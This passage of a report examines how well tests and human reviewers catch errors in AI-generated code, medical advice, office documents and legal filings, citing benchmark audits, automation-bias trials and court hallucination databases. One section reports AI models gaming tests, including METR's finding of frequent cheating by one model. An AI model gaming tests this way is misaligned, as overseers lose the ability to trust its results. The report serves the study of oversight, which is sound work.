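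These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. Even so, 59.4 percent of those 138 tasks is 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the Pro tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found that tests that checked too little were the main problem in 4.1 percent of tasks, while human engineers found this in 9.4 percent. Most of the other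 flaws make correct solutions fail.

Few audits use the same patches to measure both how often tests accept wrong code and how often they reject correct code. VentureBeat reports one by the company Datacurve, which used a language model to judge patches for 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The benchmark's tests accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong patches and rejected 24 percent of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the figures were 0.3 and 1.1 percent, so careful test writing can reduce both. The language model also makes mistakes, which makes the very low figures less certain.

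If half of a model's patches are wrong, the formula for the residual error rate implies that about 10 percent of the patches accepted by tests like SWE-Bench Pro's would be wrong. If only a fifth of the model's patches are wrong, the figure falls to about 3 percent.

Adding tests can only reduce the number of patches accepted from a fixed set, and some of the newly rejected patches may be correct. In the SWE-ABS audit, the researchers had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were too specific to the human fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every benchmark ranking should come with a record of such audits, including the hidden requirements in the benchmark's tests and a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

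### Passing the tests and passing review

A project's developers may refuse a patch even if it is correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The model passed the human developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs, but when METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches, they judged that none was ready to use.

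Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on the whole task. So even the unusable patches could have saved time.

In the second study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing which patches were human. They accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, which shows how much such judgements vary, so METR measured the AI patches against 68 percent instead of 100. On this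 scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests, and the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the passing patches.

Some patches were refused over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would revise after review. The study also found that the tests had rejected correct patches in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit found far more flawed tests, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed.

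The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tested current models against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to decide whether they would accept a change. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, which shows that current models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on large changes. The score does not measure how often maintainers would reject everyday work, because Cognition, which sells a coding agent, designed the tasks to be difficult.

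### When AI writes both the code and the tests

All these benchmarks started with tests that people wrote, but a developer may ask a model for a function and its tests in the same request. If the model misinterprets the task, the tests can contain the same error as the function. Suppose a company doesn't count paid holidays towards the 40 hours, but the model writes both the function and the tests as if it did. For someone with 8 hours of holiday and 38 hours of work, the function will wrongly add 6 hours of overtime, and the model's test for that case will pass. Coverage and mutation testing won't reveal the error, because neither checks whether the expected results are right.

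In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models wrote patches for 449 SWE-bench-style tasks and an AI tool wrote the tests. A substantial share of the patches that passed these tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers then let the models revise their code using the results of the AI-written tests.

| Model | Failed hidden tests, before revision | Failed hidden tests, after revision |
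|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 passing patches (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Revision made a pass less reliable as evidence, but it also raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o, both now old models. The results do not show how many of the failures came from a shared misunderstanding, because AI-written tests can also be incomplete and the hidden tests may have rejected some good patches.

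AI-written tests also often fail to distinguish good patches from bad ones. In SWEPatchTest, another benchmark that Wu and colleagues review, the best system's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the human fix in 59 percent of 619 tasks. They classified all the other sampled patches correctly in only 9 percent of tasks. This standard is demanding, since one misclassified patch fails the whole task. The benchmark used its own tests to determine which patches counted as correct.

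The remedy is to get the expected results from somewhere else. A payroll clerk could work out ten cases by hand before seeing the code, or the developer could take the results from last year's payslips. Asking a second model to write the tests is less reliable because different models share many mistakes.

### When a model aims at the tests

A model can also satisfy the tests without doing the task. It is most likely to do this if it can see the tests or gets feedback from them, and training that rewards passing tests can encourage this behavior. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

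In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard setup. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

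The rate also depends on the instructions and the test setup, so it does not predict how often the same model would cheat on a company's code. But it does mean that test results are weaker evidence when they come from a model under pressure to pass than from a developer who wants the program to work. Withholding some tests from the model until it has finished restores part of their value as evidence. Once the model has seen the results and revised its code, those tests are no longer independent, so the final check needs new ones.

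### Evidence from use

The most useful figure for a company would be how often AI-written changes that passed its tests later caused a fault or had to be undone, with and without human review. None of the audits above measures this. They cover patches that were never put into service, so they cannot show which errors users would have noticed or how many of those errors human review would have prevented.

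According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, OpenAI used data from its research staff's real work to estimate how often its agents finish tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. These are not defect rates, because an agent can finish a task without help and still leave a fault that appears a month later.

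### A company's own tests

Benchmark audits show that tests can accept wrong code, but not how often this happens at any particular company. Most of the evidence comes from well-known open-source Python projects, whose developers wrote the tests to confirm one specific fix. A company's test suite may be better, because developers have added to it after every past fault, or much worse. The company would also run all of its tests, while SWE-bench runs a selection.

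Models may be familiar with public code, so their results on it can overstate how well they would do on private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) set ten tasks on private code licensed from companies, including billing and tax calculations. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8 percent. The figure is rough because there were only ten tasks, and private tasks may simply be harder.

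A company can measure its own false acceptances more directly by planting realistic faults in recent changes and counting how many the suite misses. This gives the share of those faults that the tests accept, but not how often AI-written code contains such faults. To estimate the error rate among changes that passed, experienced developers can carefully review a random sample of them. If they check 60 and find none wrong, the $3/n$ rule puts the residual error rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the reviewers catch every error and future work is similar. The company should repeat the sample when it changes models.

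### Code that tests can clear alone

Tests can replace human review of code when somebody can specify the correct results independently, the tests represent the inputs well, and errors would be easy to undo. A script that converts old invoices to a new file format is a good candidate. All the inputs are known in advance, so the company can test the script on every invoice by comparing each total and date with the original. It can also keep the old files in case the script makes a mistake. A rewrite of a slow report is similar if the old version is still available for comparison.

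The pay function is close to this category if the company compares its output with several years of payslips. That would no longer be true if the overtime rules changed, because the existing payslips were calculated under the old rules. Someone who knows the new rules would then have to work out new expected results, although they might not need to read the code.

Security is harder to test because attackers look for inputs that the developers never considered. A pay function that returns the right amount but also writes everyone's bank details to a public log will pass every test of the amount. Tests for a known weakness can also miss damage caused by fixing it. *PatchBench* (2026) found that, on average, 63.4 percent of AI-written patches for security faults passed its tests of whether the program still behaved properly. Some patches removed a crash but changed what the program did with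 harmless inputs. Fuzzing and proofs can cover many more inputs, but a person still has to decide what an attacker must never be able to do.

Ordinary tests of results also miss most of what makes code easy to maintain. If a company's 40-hour week is written into the code in twelve places instead of one, every test passes until the company moves to 38 hours and a developer misses one of the twelve. Automatic tools can detect some duplication and poor formatting, but METR's maintainers also rejected patches for reasons specific to how their project worked.

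Tests also can't show that someone asked for the right program. A function can calculate weekly overtime correctly for a company whose contracts count overtime by the month. The person most likely to notice is a payroll clerk who tries the function on a real employee, and who may never have read any code.

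## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers measure how often human reviewers catch AI errors by planting mistakes in an AI's output and counting how many the reviewers correct. In several of these experiments, the reviewers missed more than half of the mistakes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of the bias from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

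| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but a wrong suggestion still led the very experienced radiologists to a wrong rating more than half the time. The gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that separates the two by including an unaided baseline. Compared with that baseline, correct AI advice made the professionals far more accurate, and incorrect advice made them less accurate.

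*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3 percent in the group with planted errors.

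Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the whole difference arose in the other three, the physicians with faulty advice scored about 23 points lower on them. On the same assumption, they still put the right diagnosis first in roughly 60 percent of the faulty cases. This suggests that they often resisted the bad advice, though some never saw it, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

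People may not know whether an AI has helped or misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They seem to have noticed that it changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

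### Code, budgets and grades

Programmers also accept faulty AI output. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 17 of 21 participants handed in code that contained both kinds of planted security flaw, and only two reported anything unusual. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a manipulated ChatGPT that recommended MD5, an outdated and insecure method of scrambling data. Many of the participants relied too much on ChatGPT.

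Experiments without planted flaws have had mixed results. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes a 47-person experiment in which participants using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Another experiment, with 58 people, found only marginal differences. In a third, with 25 people, an AI assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. These experiments measure the finished code, so they don't show how many of the AI's errors the programmers caught.

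Human reviewers miss some errors because they don't open the files that contain them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code. One AI review reported a mistake in the code that would make a paper's core data wrong, and the scientist who assessed that review commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find it.

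Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on ordinary office documents in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave 813 finance and human resources managers 20 minutes each to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions, all with planted errors. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the documents caught about 41 percent of the errors, and about 30 percent of what they flagged was not a planted error. Other managers were told that the same documents came from a human employee or from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3. On average the label made no significant difference, so most of the misses reflect how people review documents in general, not a special trust in AI.

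The label did matter in one subgroup. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those reviewing ALEX-3's work caught 30 percent of the errors, while those reviewing the tool's work caught 37 percent. The ALEX-3 reviewers also assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. This result needs replicating, because only about a quarter of the surveyed managers worked at such companies.

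Trust in an AI can also depend on the direction of its error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned it. More than 1,300 Greek teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the right mark if they had been told the grade came from an AI rather than a person. When the grade was too lenient, what they had been told made no difference. The teachers seem to have taken the AI's strictness as a sign of competence.

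Polished writing can make errors harder to catch, even when reviewers spend more time reading. In a study by the workplace software company Atlassian, people reviewing an AI-polished proposal were 22 percent less likely to flag its first flaw and 15 percent less likely to flag its second, though they spent 62 percent more time on it.

Human review has worked much better on dictated medical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians who dictated a note know what it should contain, and they have good reason to keep looking for errors when so many notes have them.

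### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and a standard example is searching X-rayed luggage for weapons. Screeners who have found nothing in 300 bags expect nothing in the next one, so they stop looking sooner and need a clearer sign before they raise an alarm. As models improve and their errors become rarer, reviewers of AI outputs face the same problem.

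Suppose an AI makes errors in 2 percent of its outputs and reviewers catch 80 percent of them. A new model cuts the error rate tenfold, to 0.2 percent. Reviewers now see an error once in 500 outputs instead of once in 50, and they catch only half of the errors. These catch rates are assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to other rates.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
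| Errors made | 200 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 10 |
| Errors left | 40 | 10 |

The residual error rate falls from about 0.4 to 0.1 percent, a fourfold improvement instead of a tenfold one. Even if the reviewers caught none of the new model's errors, 20 would remain, fewer than the 40 left with the old model. But if they had caught 95 percent of the old model's errors, only 10 would have remained, the same number as now, and the better model would not have reduced the number of errors left after review.

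The reviewers' decline is hard to see from inside the organisation because, as Naito points out, institutions observe only the errors that reviewers catch. In the example, that number falls from 160 to 10, so the AI appears to have improved 16-fold. The review time per error caught also rises, from about 6 hours with the old model to 100 hours with the new one, because reviewing 10,000 outputs at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours in both cases.

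### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers who rarely find errors also have less reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more a company must pay people to stay vigilant, because nearly all of their effort goes into checking outputs that were already right. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting any effort from reviewers grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

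To see why, suppose that checking an output takes effort worth 5 dollars to the reviewer and catches 90 percent of errors. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the finished output is right, and pays a bonus $B$ if it is. If the AI's error rate is $p$, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by $0.9\,p$. The reviewer will check only if

$$0.9\,p\,B \ge 5$$

The bonus must be at least $556 per output at an error rate of 1 percent, and $5,556 at 0.1 percent. The employer pays it for almost every output, even when the check finds nothing. Fining reviewers for errors would create the same incentive more cheaply, but few employees could pay a $5,556 fine.

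According to Wharton, companies in this position may delay adopting better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A better option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look for errors.

The argument is theoretical, and real reviewers also care about their work and reputation. Wharton asserts in its summary that professional norms are not enough, but gives no measurements. The experimental evidence is mixed. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people also tried less hard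 when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the precision of their own judgement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the theory by making effort depend also on how good workers believe the AI is.

### Limited review time

Even the most conscientious reviewers have a limited number of hours. Naito expresses this as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs in a period, $L$ the time a proper review of one takes, and $C$ the reviewers' total time. Ten people with 120 hours each per month can give 2,400 outputs half an hour apiece. If AI triples the number of outputs, the reviewers must either cut each review to ten minutes or leave two thirds of the outputs unread.

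When a promotion reduces the hours a patent examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The number of applications can also rise quickly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work grows by a constant percentage each year. At 30 percent annual growth, doubling the staff gains $\ln 2 / \ln 1.3 \approx 2.6$ years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. This argument applies mainly where anyone can submit work, as in patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital has a limited number of patients, so its reviewers may be able to keep up.

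### Remedies for missed errors

**Planted errors** can make the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant independent of the AI's accuracy. If 5 percent of the outputs contain planted errors, reviewers will encounter them at that rate however good the AI is. In the example above, a bonus of 111 dollars for each planted error caught would make checking worthwhile and cost the employer an average of only 5 dollars per output. The employer would also have to deduct money for false alarms, or reviewers could profit by flagging everything. The experiments above used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, so they don't show whether regular planting keeps people alert.

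A randomised trial supports **highlighting uncertainty**. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, and the light will be green if the other models share the mistake. A simple signal may be enough, since Agarwal and colleagues found that three levels of confidence worked about as well as exact probabilities.

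Warning people has been less effective. In Serafini and colleagues' experiment, warnings did not overcome people's reliance on ChatGPT's insecure advice. Explanations don't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

**Independent judgement** before seeing the AI's answer gives a reviewer something to compare it with. It does not fully protect against errors, since the 26 medical students whose accuracy worsened had all ranked the diagnoses themselves first. It could also make people stick to their own mistakes. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave their own judgement too much weight, and the researchers estimated that collecting that judgement separately and combining it with the AI's would add almost nothing to the best design they tested.

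Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in documents and had a language model look for them. It found 60 percent in small batches but 2.8 percent in large ones, where it also reported errors that were in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel". Human reviewers get worse for different reasons, such as fatigue, so these figures don't apply to them. The evidence on patent examiners is more relevant, and it suggests that time per item matters.

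**Second readers** can catch errors that the first reader missed. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, and that senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The senior doctors may have checked those summaries more closely if they knew an AI had written them.

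People request a second review less often when it could cost them money. Krass also reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that, in the managers' experiment, 98 percent of one group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45 percent did when an unnecessary request reduced their pay. The prospect of a second review may also make the first one worse. In the subgroup that caught fewer of ALEX-3's errors, requests for additional review rose by 44 percent.

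An AI can serve as the second reader, but people have to deal with its false alarms. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 56.5 percent of the alerts on 800 real reports were correct, and proofreading with the AI was still faster than without it. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, 17 professional developers tested another tool and found only 18 percent of its security alerts useful without significant problems.

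### What people notice without a specification

Researchers in these experiments counted only the errors they had planted, so the results understate what a reviewer can contribute. For example, a finance manager might point out that an otherwise correct budget is for a department that closed last month, but that remark would have counted as a false alarm in the managers' experiment.

People also know things the AI was never told. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were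 based partly on the same image.

Outsiders have trouble checking code against the unwritten rules of a trade. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) had AI models review five short programs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flights, though reaching either should be enough. The code looks reasonable to anyone who does not know the rule. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the program and the model. The experiment had no human reviewers, but an aircraft mechanic would probably spot the fault from a description of what the program does. Once the mechanic has written the rule down, a test can check every later version of the program against it.

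Missing content is harder to catch, even for experts. *For the record* notes that clinicians have particular trouble finding omissions in draft notes, because they must recognise what is absent. In the 800 radiology reports, omissions were the most common type of error.

### From experiments to experts at work

Most of these experiments had far more errors than reviewers normally see. The AI's advice was wrong in 30 percent of Dratsch's later mammograms and in half of the physicians' cases, and every document the managers received had errors. By comparison, the 800 emergency radiology reports contained 117 errors. The prevalence effect suggests that people at work miss a larger share of errors than people in experiments do.

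Other differences could make experts at work more careful. The physicians diagnosed fictional patients, so their mistakes harmed nobody. They also had little time to learn where the AI tends to fail. At a hospital, they could examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people more than familiarity with AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study with written breast-imaging cases, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among more highly trained radiologists as among less trained ones. The Greek teachers who were most confident with technology were among the least likely to correct a harsh AI grade. But subject knowledge has limits. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which doctors failed to notice that a treatment did nothing, even though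 patients recovered at the same rate without it. The doctors' results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their ordinary work. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within 10 percentage points. But if the planted errors are as rare as real ones, say one in 500 outputs, reviewers must check 50,000 outputs to see 100 of them. Planting errors more often gives an estimate sooner, but it probably overstates the share that reviewers catch in normal work.

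## Checking when no automatic test of correctness exists

No program can decide whether a legal argument is sound or a diagnosis is right. Programs can check parts of such outputs, for example whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, and people have to judge the rest. These checks catch many errors, but a brief can pass several of them and still misstate the law.

### The oracle problem

Software testers have an *oracle problem* when they have no practical way to tell whether a program's output is correct. For example, nobody knows what answer a program that simulates the climate in 2100 should give. Many of the outputs that people now request from AI present the same problem.

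Sometimes people disagree about what a correct output would be. Two people at the same meeting may differ over whether its summary should mention a proposal that everyone rejected. In a lawsuit, the two sides argue for different readings of the same cases, and an appeal court may overrule the judge who chose between them.

In other work, people find out whether an answer was right only much later, or never. A doctor who diagnoses a chest infection may learn weeks later that the patient had a tumour. If the patient recovers, the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. A forecast that gives sales a 70 percent chance of rising is compatible with either result. Someone could collect 100 such forecasts and check whether sales rose in about 70 of them, but the company has to act on each forecast long before that.

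A correct answer may also exist but take as much work to find as the original task did. If an AI reports that no court has ruled on a question, a lawyer can confirm this only by searching for such a ruling. Expert judgement takes a lot of time even in mathematics, where experts usually agree in the end. For First Proof, a test of AI models on research problems, 30 mathematicians spent two days in June 2026 refereeing answers to ten questions, according to Harvard FAS. That is six working days of expert time per question, although people had solved each problem in at most eight pages.

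### Court filings with invented cases

The best-documented errors in this kind of work are invented court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In effect, they had asked ChatGPT to confirm its own output. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

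Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected such cases in a database since April 2025, using referrals, targeted searches and automatic extraction. With a few exceptions, the database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

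The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. A delay in finding cases may explain part of the fall. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, roughly 1,600 of the listed decisions date from before 17 May, about 150 more than the database contained that day. The counts for the latest quarters will therefore probably rise.

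Other collections use different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 entries for the United Kingdom, including suspected and disputed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. A database lookup could not have exposed that problem, because a victim statement should express what the person wants to say, and only the mother can fully check that.

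Courts have begun to penalise people who sign filings without checking them. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed filings that cited invented and misrepresented authorities. The court found that all five had broken the rule on signing court papers, though it released one of them from further sanctions. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). These penalties make the people who should check a filing bear some of the loss from an error.

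### What the court records leave out

A list of cases contains only the errors that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about. It also leaves out how many filings used AI. The 376 cases in the third quarter would be about 1 percent of AI-assisted filings if there were 40,000 of them, or about 0.01 percent if there were 4 million. Nobody knows how many errors lawyers caught before filing. Bryan Garner, who writes a column on legal language, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

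People also made citation errors before AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. Roughly 6 percent of citations were defective every year, and the researchers detected no spike after lawyers began to use AI. One reason is that it is very hard for a program to distinguish a citation AI invented from one a person mistyped. Any increase may also have been too small to detect. If AI had invented one citation in every thousand, the defective share would have risen only from 6 to about 6.1 percent. Unlike an invented citation, one with a small mistake often still leads the reader to the right case.

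Researchers can measure how often a model invents citations by giving it a fixed set of tasks and checking every result. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of the models behind ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the results. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 models, 1.2 percent for the best GPT-4o models from 2024, and 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 was the newest model tested, so the results do not contradict Charlotin's view that the models of 2026 are better.

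For a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. Because the journalists examined every answer in the set, these figures are error rates, unlike the court counts. But they apply to the questions the broadcasters chose and to assistants that have since changed. Readers with different standards, such as for how much context an answer should give, might also have accepted some of the answers.

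### Real cases that do not support the argument

A brief can misstate the law even if all its cases exist. In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that one of them had revised with an AI tool. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the other side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). A program that checked every quotation against the cited decisions would have passed those sentences because they no longer contained any quotations.

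The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Brinsa reports that more than 200 of the firm's employees had received training and that the firm had a policy on AI use. The judge did not penalize the firm, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally.

Liu and colleagues give an example of an error that checking the citation alone would miss. A lawyer in a defamation case wrote that a Pennsylvania court, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had required plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words. The decision is real, and the volume and page number in the citation are correct. A program that looks up the citation will find the case, and one that compares the names will find a match. But the decision contains no such requirement, and somebody can find the error only by comparing the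 sentence in the brief with the decision.

Even a case that supports the sentence may be the wrong one to cite. A later court may have overturned it, so lawyers look it up in a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions treated earlier ones. The argument may also harm the client. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch such a concession.

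### Looking up sources and testing whether they support the claim

Looking up a citation takes seconds, and the lookup's reliability depends mostly on how complete the database is. CourtListener, a free American database, contains more than 18 million citations, but Liu and colleagues' test set included 129 correct citations that it could not find. An AI checker based on Qwen3.5 wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of these as invented, while one based on GPT-5 flagged 24.0 percent because it looked for other evidence first. A free Canadian database has nearly all of that country's recent decisions, so a failed lookup there is much better evidence that a case does not exist.

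Testing whether a source supports a claim requires reading both. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added AI-written descriptions of cases, many of them wrong. The GPT-5 checker could search legal databases and the web, and it took an average of 17 steps per excerpt. The table combines its results from the paper and from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

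| Error in the brief | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 84.0% |
| The quotation has altered words | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Wrong page numbers were hard to catch mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

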